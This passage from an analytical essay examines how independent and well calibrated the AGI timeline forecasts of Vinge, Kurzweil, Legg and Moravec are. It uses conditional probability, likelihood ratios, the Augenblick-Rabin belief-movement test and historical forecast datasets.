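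**Vinge and Legg** have the weakest documented link. Legg used Vinge's term in a 2009 talk on "the singularity" and extrapolated the same hardware trend, but he doesn't mention Vinge when he explains his date. His original date of 2025 fell within Vinge's range, but that range was 25 years wide, so the overlap isn't surprising.

All three men also moved in overlapping circles. Legg worked at Webmind, Ben Goertzel's company, and TIME calls Goertzel his former boss. On the Google DeepMind podcast, Legg recalled that this was a year or so before he suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", a suggestion TIME dates to 2002. So he was working for someone who wanted to build thinking machines at about the time he read Kurzweil. Moravec's ideas circulated among transhumanists, people who want to use technology to extend human abilities. In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Bostrom (1998) told a mailing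 list about a new paper by Moravec in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Legg gave his Halloween talk to a British transhumanist group.

Kurzweil helped found the Singularity Summit conferences, and Vinge and Legg both spoke at them. But the first Summit was in 2006, when all three had been forecasting for years, so the Summits can't be where the dates came from. They may have made it easier to keep an unpopular date, since people there took it seriously.

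### How much is the agreement worth?

Suppose three forecasters are each typically wrong by ten years. If their errors are independent, early and late errors will partly cancel, and the average of the three dates will typically be wrong by only 5.8 years. If they all make the same mistake, the average will be no more accurate than any one of the dates.

Most cases are somewhere in between. Let *n* be the number of forecasters and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If all the forecasters are equally reliable, the average squared error of their combined forecast is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single forecaster. For *m* independent forecasters it would be 1/*m* times. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the group is worth:

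*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For three forecasters who are each typically wrong by ten years, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Independent opinions | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 8.2 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 9.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |

We can't measure the correlation between Vinge's, Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts from a single event, so we have to guess it from what the three shared. A correlation of 0.8 seems reasonable for Kurzweil and Legg, and 0.5 for each of them with Vinge. The formula also works with the average of the three correlations, which is 0.6, and gives 1.4 independent opinions. Assuming a stronger influence from Moravec would lower that number, but no plausible guess would bring it close to three.

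There is some direct evidence that their errors are related. Kurzweil's forecasts of computing speed and price were all too early, and Legg's forecast for supercomputers in 2030 almost certainly is too. Both expected the exponential trend to continue more strongly than it did. If cheap computing matters less to intelligence than they thought, they will both be wrong about AGI in the same direction.

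The three dates also agree less closely than they seem to. In the early 2000s, Legg's date was 2025, Kurzweil's was 2029 and Vinge's was a range from 2005 to 2030. They began to look close only after Legg switched from giving his most likely year to giving his average year, and other people began to quote only the end of Vinge's range.

### Similar inputs, different decades

People who use the same good method should get similar answers, so their agreement shouldn't count against them. If two surveyors measure a field with the same tape, the second measurement can show whether the first surveyor misread the tape, but not whether the tape is the wrong length. Legg's date is a check of this kind on Kurzweil's. Legg started from similar premises, reasoned for himself and got an answer four years earlier, so Kurzweil probably didn't make a gross mistake in getting from those premises to a date.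 Agreement among people who accept the same premises can't show whether those premises are right, however many people agree.

Moravec's own forecasts show that the shared inputs could also lead to a date later than the 2020s. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI improves at the same pace as researchers get faster computers, and predicted that cheap machines would have enough power in the 2020s. But in *Rise of the Robots*, an article from about the time Kurzweil's book came out, he expected computers with that power to start rivalling human intelligence only by 2050.

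Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 200 times Moravec's figure, but his date was 21 years earlier. If these estimates had determined the dates, Moravec's would have been the earlier one. By Kurzweil's price formula, $1,000 would have bought, in 2016, the 10¹⁴ operations per second that Moravec attributed to the brain.

They differed in how much time they allowed for software. Moravec believed that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake when they tried to program conscious reasoning, because most human intelligence is unconscious and depends on a huge store of knowledge. He expected robots to acquire it in stages, much as animals did through evolution, which takes a long time even with good hardware. Kurzweil expected brain scans to provide a shortcut.

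| Forecaster | Operations per second in a brain | When computers match it | Human-level AI | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | About 1988 | Perhaps the 1980s | Ready almost at once |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Before 2010 for $10 million, by 2030 for $1,000 | 2028, on one reading | Ready soon after the hardware, on the same reading |
| Moravec, late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | 2020s, in cheap machines | By 2050 | Robots develop in stages |
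| Kurzweil, 1999 to 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2020 to 2023, for $1,000 | 2029 | People copy the brain |
| Legg, 2009 | No figure in his post | Computing "unlikely to be the issue anymore" | 2028 | Neuroscience gives hints, machine learning does the rest |

The choice of computer also greatly affects the forecast date. Moravec's 1988 figures imply that a $10 million machine reaches any given speed twenty years before a $1,000 one, so two people could agree about the brain's computing power and the hardware trend and still give dates two decades apart. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson pointed out to Moravec that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing everyone else. He asked whether Moravec would endorse that, or whether progress depended instead on the largest machine available to anyone.

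Other people who knew the hardware argument reached a wide range of conclusions. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* includes Marcus Hutter, Legg's doctoral supervisor, who in 2012 expected human-level AI not much later than the 2030s because he thought software would lag only slightly behind hardware. It also includes the philosopher David Chalmers, who would say only that human-level AI was more likely than not this century, and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who rejected Kurzweil's singularity date mainly because he expected slower progress in brain science and AI. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss guessed in 2009 that human-level AI was about eight years away. After reading Kurzweil's 2005 book, Aaronson wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* that people might have superintelligent AI in a century, but he thought this less likely than many of his readers did.

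A survey from January 2011 is especially informative because its respondents belonged to the same circles as Legg. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute polled participants at its conference on the effects of AGI, and *Timeline of AI timelines* gives their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI as 2050. The speakers included Moshe Looks, whom Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, described to GiveWell (2011) as Google's lead AGI developer.

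To forecast a date in the 2020s, Vinge, Kurzweil and Legg each had to believe that the software would come quickly, which the data they shared couldn't establish. They gave different reasons for believing it. This judgement is the most independent part of their agreement, and also the part for which they had the least evidence.

### Are the newer dates independent?

Many people in the 2020s have named years close to 2028, but some of their forecasts clearly derive from the earlier ones, so they are not independent confirmation. Branwen, for example, learned the argument from Moravec and Kurzweil, then followed Legg's blog, where he saw the old trends with updated numbers. He was not convinced until GPT-3. His support is still stronger evidence than that of someone who believed Kurzweil from the start, because he could have rejected the argument.

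The company founders are harder to judge. Demis Hassabis met Legg in 2009 and started DeepMind with him a year later. Their third co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, called Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* "essential reading". Legg also told Patel that he had known "Dario", evidently Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, since about 2005. These people surely knew the date 2028 long before they had reason to believe it, but they didn't necessarily copy it. Hassabis changed his estimate twice in 2026 as the technology improved, which he would have had no reason to do if he were just repeating Legg.

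Geoffrey Hinton's and Yoshua Bengio's forecasts are better evidence. Both had thought Legg's forecast crazy, so they were unlikely to adopt it, and they changed their minds in response to what AI systems could do. But their range of five to twenty years doesn't support 2028 any more than 2040.

The newer forecasters also share evidence. Nearly all of them saw the same language models improve at the same time, so if that progress is a misleading guide to how close AGI is, they will all be misled together. In the formula, the number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/*r*, however many forecasters there are. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent opinions, and a thousand are worth less than two.

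A forecast adds more evidence if it doesn't depend on the old argument. The AI Futures Project's model, for example, relies on measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete and how much AI speeds up research, not on an estimate of the brain's computing power. If Moravec's comparison between retinas and computers turned out to be meaningless, Kurzweil would lose one of his main reasons for 2029, but the project wouldn't have to change its calculations. However, its forecasters had data from 2026, so their support for a date in the late 2020s wouldn't show that anyone had good grounds for choosing one a quarter of a century earlier.

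## Can a date that never moves be well calibrated?

A fixed date can be well calibrated if the forecaster gave very little probability to the years that have already passed, or if AI progress has offset the evidence from those years passing without AGI. In 2011 and again in September 2026, Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028. His 2011 figures implied a roughly 39% chance that AGI would arrive by 2025, so its failure to arrive should have lowered his forecast a lot. To stay at 50%, he needed evidence about 4.4 times as likely if AGI was coming by 2028 as if it was coming later. AI's progress since 2012 could plausibly be evidence that strong, but when Legg restated his date, he didn't explain how he had weighed that progress against the years without AGI.

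### What waiting does to a forecast

Let F(*t*) be the probability a forecaster originally gave to AGI arriving by the end of year *t*. If year *t* ends without AGI, the chance that it arrives by some later year *T* becomes

P(by *T* | not by *t*) = (F(*T*) − F(*t*)) / (1 − F(*t*))

This follows from the definition of conditional probability. The numerator is the chance that AGI arrives after *t* but no later than *T*, and the denominator is the chance that it hasn't arrived by *t*.

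To apply the formula to Legg's 2011 answers (10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050), we need a curve that passes near all three. A log-normal distribution of the waiting time from 2011 works well. Its median is 17 years, which gives 2028. Its other parameter, sigma, sets the spread. Matching Legg's 10% point exactly requires a sigma of 0.69, and matching his 90% point requires 0.65. If we use 0.67, the curve reaches 10% after 7.2 years instead of 7, and 90% after 40.1 years instead of 39.

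In 1,000 futures that follow this curve, AGI arrives by 2025 in 386, between 2026 and 2028 in 114, and later in the other 500. We now know that it didn't arrive by 2025, which leaves 614 futures. The chance of AGI by 2028 is therefore 114 out of 614, or 19%, and the median moves to about 2035.

The next table repeats the calculation for other years, assuming the only new evidence is that AGI has not yet arrived. The last column shows the likelihood ratio that other evidence would need to bring the chance back to 50%. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if AGI arrives by 2028, divided by its probability if AGI arrives later.

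| No AGI by the end of | Median | Chance by 2028 | Ratio needed to stay at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2029 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 2020 | 2031 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 28% | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 2035 | 19% | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 2036 | 13% | 6.7 |
| 2027 | 2037 | 7% | 14 |

For 2025, the odds of arrival by 2028 are 114 to 500. Making them even takes evidence that is about 4.4 times (500/114) as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Keeping the estimate at 50% therefore becomes a bolder claim every year. In 2018 Legg could have repeated it with very little new evidence in its favor, but at the end of 2027 he would need strong evidence that AGI was only months away.

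Legg's 2009 forecast was narrower, so the passing of years without AGI changes it less. Its mode was 2025 and its mean 2028, or 16 and 19 years after 2009. In a log-normal distribution, the mean divided by the mode equals e^(1.5σ²). Setting this to 19/16 gives a σ of 0.34 and a median of 17.9 years, near 2027. This curve gave AGI a 37% chance of arriving by 2025, almost the same as the 2011 curve, but much more of its remaining probability falls in the next few years. Non-arrival by 2025 moves the median only to about 2030 and leaves a 32% chance of arrival by 2028. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2 is enough to raise that chance to 50%.

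The fitted distribution matches the 2009 forecast imperfectly, since its middle 90% runs from 2019 to 2040, while Legg gave 2018 to 2036. The starting year is also an assumption. If we count from 1999, when Legg says he began to predict 2025, the median after non-arrival is 2031 and the ratio is 2.8. The 2009 forecast therefore needed a ratio between two and three, compared with more than four for the 2011 answers.

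All of this assumes that AGI hasn't arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that when Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman announced its arrival in September, neither gave a definition or a test. Test results can also depend heavily on the set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to work out the goals of unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone who agrees with Brockman should consider Legg's 2009 forecast very accurate, since 2026 is within a year of its median. Legg himself disagrees with Brockman, so he has to treat 2026 as another year without AGI.

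### Vinge's range is running out

Vinge gave no probabilities. Suppose he meant a 90% chance that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between the start of 2005 and the end of 2030, spread evenly over those 26 years, with 5% before and 5% after. The last 5% includes the possibility that it never arrives.

Vinge was right not to change his range in 2003, when he wrote that he still found it reasonable. Even if we remove the whole 5% for the years before 2005, the chance of "after 2030" rises only from 5% to 5.3%.

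By the end of 2026, however, only four of the 26 years remain, with 13.8% of the original probability. The chance of "after 2030" is then 5/(5 + 13.8), or roughly a quarter, and the median has moved from the end of 2017 to the autumn of 2029. If a miss would have surprised Vinge less, and we put 10% on each side instead of 5%, the chance of "after 2030" is 45%. If a miss would have astonished him, and we put 1% on each side, it is 6%.

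The chance of arrival within the next year has gone up. On the 90% reading, it was below 4% at the start of 2005 and is 18% at the end of 2026, although the chance of arrival by 2030 has dropped from 95% to 73%. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes this pattern in searches that keep failing. Someone who looks for a lost letter in a desk and finds drawer after drawer empty grows less sure that the letter is there, but more hopeful about the next drawer. People who say AGI is closer than ever and people who say it is overdue can therefore both be right.

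In 2011, an online discussion titled *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* asked when people should start to lower their estimate for the following ten years if AI keeps failing to take off. On Legg's 2011 curve, the chance of AGI within ten years rises from 21% in 2011 to a peak of 51% around 2029, then falls very slowly, to 47% in 2050. A forecaster with this curve should keep moving the date later, but would have no reason to give up on AGI within ten years.

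### The eclipse defence

Astronomers expect a total eclipse of the Sun over southern Spain and North Africa on 2 August 2027. They gave no probability to earlier dates for this eclipse, so nobody thinks less of the forecast because it didn't happen in 2026.

The best defence of a date that never moves is that, like an eclipse forecast, it needn't change as the date gets closer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg with pioneering forecasts based on the brain's computing power. On such a model, it is no surprise that AGI didn't exist in 2012, because computers weren't yet powerful enough.

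Legg's account of his reasoning fits this defence. In 2023 he told Patel that models could now start to train on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and he called this the "first unlocking step". If he had expected nothing before that step, the quiet years before 2020 shouldn't have worried him.

We can test the defence with a forecaster whose prediction for AGI's arrival is a bell curve centred on the end of 2028, with a standard deviation of three years. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, the forecaster's probability that it will arrive by the end of 2028 falls slowly at first. It is still 49.8% at the end of 2020. It is 41% at the end of 2025, when evidence with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5 would restore it to 50%, and 33% at the end of 2026. A confident trend model therefore justifies an almost constant date for a long time, but not right up to the deadline.

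Legg can't fully use this defence, because he did give the early years some probability. The narrow bell curve gives AGI about a 1 in 2,300 chance of arriving by 2018, but in 2011 he gave it 1 in 10. He may have wanted to allow for a surprise breakthrough that needed less computing. That would have been sensible, but it means he had probability to reassign when no such breakthrough came.

The computing trend doesn't support such a narrow curve, because a 100-fold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power moves the date by about ten years. If the standard deviation is ten years instead of three, and human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2025, the chance that it arrives by 2028 is 19%, and the forecaster needs a ratio of 4.2. Those figures almost match the ones from Legg's 2011 answers. Allowing for the trend's uncertainty therefore removes most of the protection that the trend was supposed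 to give.

Kurzweil gave no probabilities for other years after 1999, so we can't do the same calculation for him. If he really assigns nearly all the probability to 2029, then almost none of it is ruled out until that year ends without human-level AI, when nearly all of it would be.

Someone at the opposite extreme from an astronomer knows only that researchers have been trying to build AGI since 1956 and haven't succeeded. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) starts from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for such cases. The rule assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success, and that every chance from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start. After *N* failures, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(*N* + 2). After 64 failures, it is 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

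Under Laplace's rule, after *N* years without AGI, the chance of getting it within the next *N* + 1 years is even. The median date therefore moves two years later for every year that passes. If the yearly chance were known and constant, the median would move one year later per year, so it would always be the same number of years away. Legg's 2011 curve falls between these cases and the eclipse, whose predicted date stays fixed. Its median moved seven years later between 2011 and 2025, and now moves about a year later per year.

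Davidson thinks Laplace's rule sets the odds far too high, because it assumes a 50% chance of success in the first year. He prefers a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, which gives AGI a 4% chance by 2036. The figure rises to 15% if he treats each increase in computing, rather than each calendar year, as an attempt, because computing grows so fast that many of the attempts fall in the next few years. This is a milder version of the eclipse defence, in which recent years count for more than the 1960s but nobody claims to know the threshold. His overall estimate in 2021 was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

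Davidson also found that the long failure to build AGI was only weak evidence against its arriving soon. To give it much less than a 5% chance by 2036, someone would need to have thought in 1956 that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. So the decades of failure don't do much to discredit the forecasts by Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge. But Davidson's approach doesn't support Legg's confidence either. Legg's 2011 curve gives AGI a 72% chance by 2036, and raising Davidson's 8% even to 50% would take evidence 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

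### Was deep learning good enough news?

AI has made a lot of progress since 2011. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs by a wide margin. AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, GPT-3 followed in 2020 and ChatGPT in 2022, and by 2025 AI systems could carry out long programming tasks by themselves.

For this record to have a likelihood ratio of 4.4, it must have had at most a 23% chance of happening in a world where AGI comes after 2028. (Its chance in a world where AGI comes by 2028 can't exceed 100%, and 100 divided by 4.4 is 23.) People who expected AGI late are a reasonable guide to what such a world should have looked like, and AI progressed faster than they thought it would. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI wouldn't write simple Python code until around 2027, and a year later they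 said 2025. AI could arguably do it in 2023 and definitely by 2024. GPT-3 also won over Gwern Branwen. This evidence doesn't give an exact ratio, but 4.4 doesn't seem too high.

It is harder for Legg himself to justify staying at 50% by pointing to deep learning's success, because he had predicted some of it, and evidence that a forecaster already expected can't move the forecast much. Suppose that in 2011 Legg had been 90% sure of roughly the progress that followed. Even if he thought that progress was certain in every world with AGI by 2028, he must have given it at least a 80% chance in the others. The likelihood ratio would then be at most 1.25, which isn't nearly enough to offset the years that have passed without AGI.

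Legg could escape this problem if he had thought the progress merely more likely than not. If the progress was certain given AGI by 2028 and had a 23% chance otherwise, its overall chance in 2011 was 61%. Someone could reasonably say "I expect this" at 61%, and then update by the full ratio of 4.4 when it happened. But Gato, the closest match to the proto-AGI that Legg had expected by the end of 2019, came late, so some of the progress was less encouraging than he had hoped.

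The good news and the waiting don't have to cancel exactly, because few people can tell a 45% chance from a 55% one. If "50%" covers anything from 40% to 60%, evidence with a likelihood ratio between 2.9 and 6.6 would have justified still saying 50% at the end of 2025. At the end of 2020, the acceptable range was 1.0 to 2.3. Legg therefore needed most of the good news to arrive after 2020, and a lot of it did.

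The fit is less convincing around 2020. By then, the wait alone should have lowered Legg's probability for 2028 by only ten percentage points, and researchers had already seen AlphaGo, the transformer and GPT-3. If those advances together multiplied the odds by more than 2.3, his probability should have been above 60%. His estimate may have been that high at the time. His recorded estimates for 2028 date from 2011, 2023, 2025 and 2026, and giving the same figure on a few occasions doesn't prove that he never changed his mind in between.

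When Legg spoke to Patel in 2023, he needed a ratio of about 2.5. He said there had been a fundamental change, because people now knew how to build models with some degree of understanding. He saw relatively clear ways to fix most of the models' weaknesses and no big obstacles. When Patel asked what the most likely reason would be if AGI still hadn't arrived in 2029, Legg said he didn't know. All this is good news about AI, and it could easily justify a ratio of 2.5. But he presented the 50% as the result of his old reasoning about computing and data, and he didn't mention that twelve of the seventeen years had passed.

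A stable forecast can be more transparent than that. Lifland and colleagues also reported in August 2026 that their dates had hardly changed, but they had just replaced their main method. The old method extrapolated the length of programming tasks AI could complete, while the new one was based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Readers could see that the forecasters had used new evidence and reached roughly the same dates.

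Legg's revision in November 2026 was small compared with his September forecast. Going from 50% to 65% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, which the autumn's mathematical proofs alone could supply. Todd also found that someone who allowed six to 18 months for AI company leaders' six-month predictions would have done quite well.

The revision is much larger when measured from his 2011 answers. With 2026 nearly over, a 65% chance by the end of 2028 requires a total ratio of about 12.5. If "before 2028" means by the end of 2027, the required ratio is about 26. For the narrower 2009 curve, the ratios are 6 and 14. Ratios this large are possible after a year like 2026, but a critic could argue that they are excessive.

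### How much should beliefs move?

We have had to guess how strong the evidence was. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), by the economists Augenblick and Rabin, develops a test that avoids this by using only a person's stated probabilities.

"Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating", by Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, measures movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. It measures uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50%, at 0.25, and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds without becoming surer are therefore probably overreacting to evidence, while people who become sure with very little movement are probably underreacting to it.

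Two coin tosses show how it works. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the chance drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The first coin lands each way half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, equal to the starting uncertainty.

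If Legg's November revision kept the old deadline, his probability of AGI by 2028 rose from 50% to 65%. The movement is 0.15² = 0.0225, and his uncertainty fell by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.2275. He passes the test exactly, but so would anyone updating from 50%. When a probability moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*), which is zero when *p* is 50%. Augenblick and Rabin point out that their test can never detect a mistake in an update from 50%, the probability Legg held for fifteen years.

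The test is also much better at detecting too much movement than too little. If someone starts at 50% and their total movement exceeds 2.69, we can reject correct updating with 95% confidence. There is no such limit for too little movement in a single forecast. Augenblick and Rabin's example is a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe before election day. If he starts with a 50% chance and 100 days to go, each quiet day raises his chance by about half a percentage point, and the total movement if he wins is only about 0.003. The average over all campaigns is still 0.25, because a gaffe makes his chance collapse. An observer who saw just one quiet campaign might wrongly conclude that the forecaster wasn't paying attention.

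More forecasts would help, but it would take many. For 200 independent questions that start at 50% and are all eventually settled, the total movement should average 50 and lie between 14.6 and 85.4 with 95% probability. With 20 questions, Augenblick and Rabin's method still gives no lower limit, only an upper limit of 16.2. They consider these limits very conservative and use a more powerful test for large data sets, but that test doesn't help with one man's forecast of one event.

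A person can also pass the test while ignoring evidence. Someone who never heard about GPT-3 but updated correctly on everything else would look like a correct forecaster who had less information. We therefore can't use the test to determine whether Legg gave deep learning the right weight.

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified, which means the forecasters changed their minds too much on average. This is a small point in favour of a man who kept to his date, since his critics suspect him of changing his mind too little. But geopolitical questions typically close within months or a few years, and people might not have the same habits when a forecast runs for decades.

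The rule also applies to dates. A forecaster should expect the squared changes in their average date to add up to the fall in the variance around it. The 2009 curve has a standard deviation of 6.6 years, so its variance is about 44. Legg should therefore have expected his squared changes between 2009 and the arrival of AGI to total about 44, which could be eleven changes of two years each or one of nearly seven. He kept the mean at 2028 in 2011, and his later forecasts stayed centred on that year, yet he seems to have become much surer of it. In December 2025 he guessed one to five more years, a far narrower range than 2018 to 2036.

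On average, a forecaster who becomes that much more certain should have moved the date along the way. This is the best statistical reason to suspect that Legg updated too little, but it isn't proof, because even a forecaster who updates correctly will sometimes receive news that confirms the original date.

The outcome at the end of 2028 won't settle whether Legg was well calibrated. It will be evidence for either Legg or a less optimistic critic, but AGI's arrival would be stronger evidence than its absence. If the critic gives AGI a 10% chance by 2028, against Legg's 50%, its arrival would favour Legg by five to one, while its absence would favour the critic by only 1.8 to one. We would need about a hundred independent forecasts from Legg to check that events he calls 50% likely happen between 40% and 60% of the time.

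## How surprising is it that some old forecasts look good?

It would be surprising if no old forecast looked good in 2026. People have been naming dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and the median date in one large collection of their forecasts is 2030, so luck can easily explain why somebody named a year near 2029. Luck is a weaker explanation for Kurzweil, because he was already famous for predicting 2029 when most experts expected a much longer wait. Legg also published his forecast early, but he became well known later, as a founder of DeepMind.

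### Seventy years of dates

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced many famous predictions to their sources. I. J. Good changed his date repeatedly. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, to within a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, give or take ten years.

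Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

Some of the best-known failed forecasts are less clear than their reputation suggests. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon's twenty-year forecast of 1960 is also milder in context. In the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts he meant human-level AI. Exaggerating the old failures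 makes the surviving forecasts look more special than they are.

Ordinary researchers were more cautious even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the field's earlier mistakes. Many of the later dates came from futurists and a few researchers who still worked on general intelligence.

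The table adds some of the less famous forecasts. Good's dates come from Muehlhauser, and the others from AI Impacts' list of timeline analyses.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted date | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. J. Good | 1962 | 1978 | Missed |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | 1994, give or take ten years | Missed |
| Ray Solomonoff | 1985 | Between 1996 and 2050, for some technical professions | Open |
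| David Waltz | 1988 | About 2037 | Open |
| Dani Eder | 1993 | 2035 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 1996 | 2021, for a singularity | Missed |
| Nick Bostrom | 1998 | By 2033, for superintelligence | Open |
| Peter Voss | 2007 | Within ten years, probably within five | Missed |

Yudkowsky, who later became a leading voice on the dangers of AI, extrapolated trends in computer hardware, as Kurzweil did, and added a simple model of machines that speed up their own improvement. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued only that a date in the first third of the century was plausible. In 2008 he added that he didn't think it was more than 50% likely.

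### The dataset and the mistake in it

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of such forecasts as a group. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, so a range like Vinge's 2005 to 2030 would become 2017.

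Gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common, and seven forecasts were for years after 2100. But many forecasters expected AI in a similar number of years from when they were writing. Of the 62 forecasts that Armstrong and Sotala classed as expert, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than amateurs, and that newer forecasts probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

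Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to be bad at predicting human-level AI, because people develop good judgement when they soon find out whether they were right, and these forecasters may wait decades. They also tested a popular suspicion that forecasters choose dates just early enough for AI to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasters they could check named a date within five years of the end of their own expected lifespan, so that motive doesn't explain the pattern.

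Armstrong and Sotala's finding about experts was based on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data didn't record who was an expert. It had a column for how each forecaster had reached a date, and exactly 62 forecasts had the entry "expert authority". Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read this as a label for experts, which put Kurzweil, Moravec and Good in both the expert and non-expert groups, because each appeared more than once. Sotala accepted the correction in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) and noted that Katja Grace of AI Impacts could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

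Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecasters' actual work:

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data that leaves out duplicates and survey results and contains 65 forecasts. By Armstrong's method, their median is still 2030. AI Impacts also recorded the year from which each forecaster seemed to consider AI more likely than not. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median such year was 2030 for the six futurists, 2033 for the 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. The first two groups are small, but within them Kurzweil's 2029 was an ordinary date for a futurist, and Legg's 2028 was only five years earlier than the AGI researchers'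 median.

The comparison with failed forecasts is also flawed, as AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, one person predicted AI in ten years, another in twenty and a third in thirty. By 2012, all three ten-year forecasts would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year forecasts and one of the thirty-year ones. The failures skew toward short forecasts, even though people made the same mix of forecasts each time. So if failed forecasts look like the whole collection, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones.

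AI Impacts therefore compared forecasts from before and after 2000 directly. Both groups had a similar spread of predicted waits until human-level AI, although the six forecasts from before 1980 were more optimistic. This is some evidence that forecasters paid little attention to the state of the technology, which had changed a great deal. It isn't conclusive, because someone who starts out very unsure can reasonably expect about the same wait after another decade without human-level AI.

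### What chance would produce

Suppose 20 people had each picked a year at random from 2000 to 2060. Five of those 61 years, 2027 to 2031, are close enough to the dates of Legg, Kurzweil and Vinge to impress people today. On average, 1.6 of the 20 people would pick one of those five years. The chance that all 20 would miss is (56/61)²⁰, or 18%, so there is an 82% chance that at least one forecast would look impressive today.

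Real forecasters didn't spread their dates evenly, but we can roughly allow for that. In Armstrong and Sotala's data, 34 of the 95 forecasts were for 16 to 25 years ahead, or about 3.6% for each year in that range. A blog post about the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, gives figures that imply about 1.7% for each year from 26 to 30 years ahead. The years 2027 to 2031 were 18 to 22 years away in 2009, in the middle of the 16-to-25-year range, and 28 to 32 years away in 1999, just beyond it.

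| How forecasters choose a year | Chance that one forecast falls in 2027 to 2031 | Chance that at least one of 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 2000 to 2060 | 8% | 82% |
| In 1999, with the dataset's pattern | 9% | 85% |
| In 2009, with the dataset's pattern | 18% | 98% |

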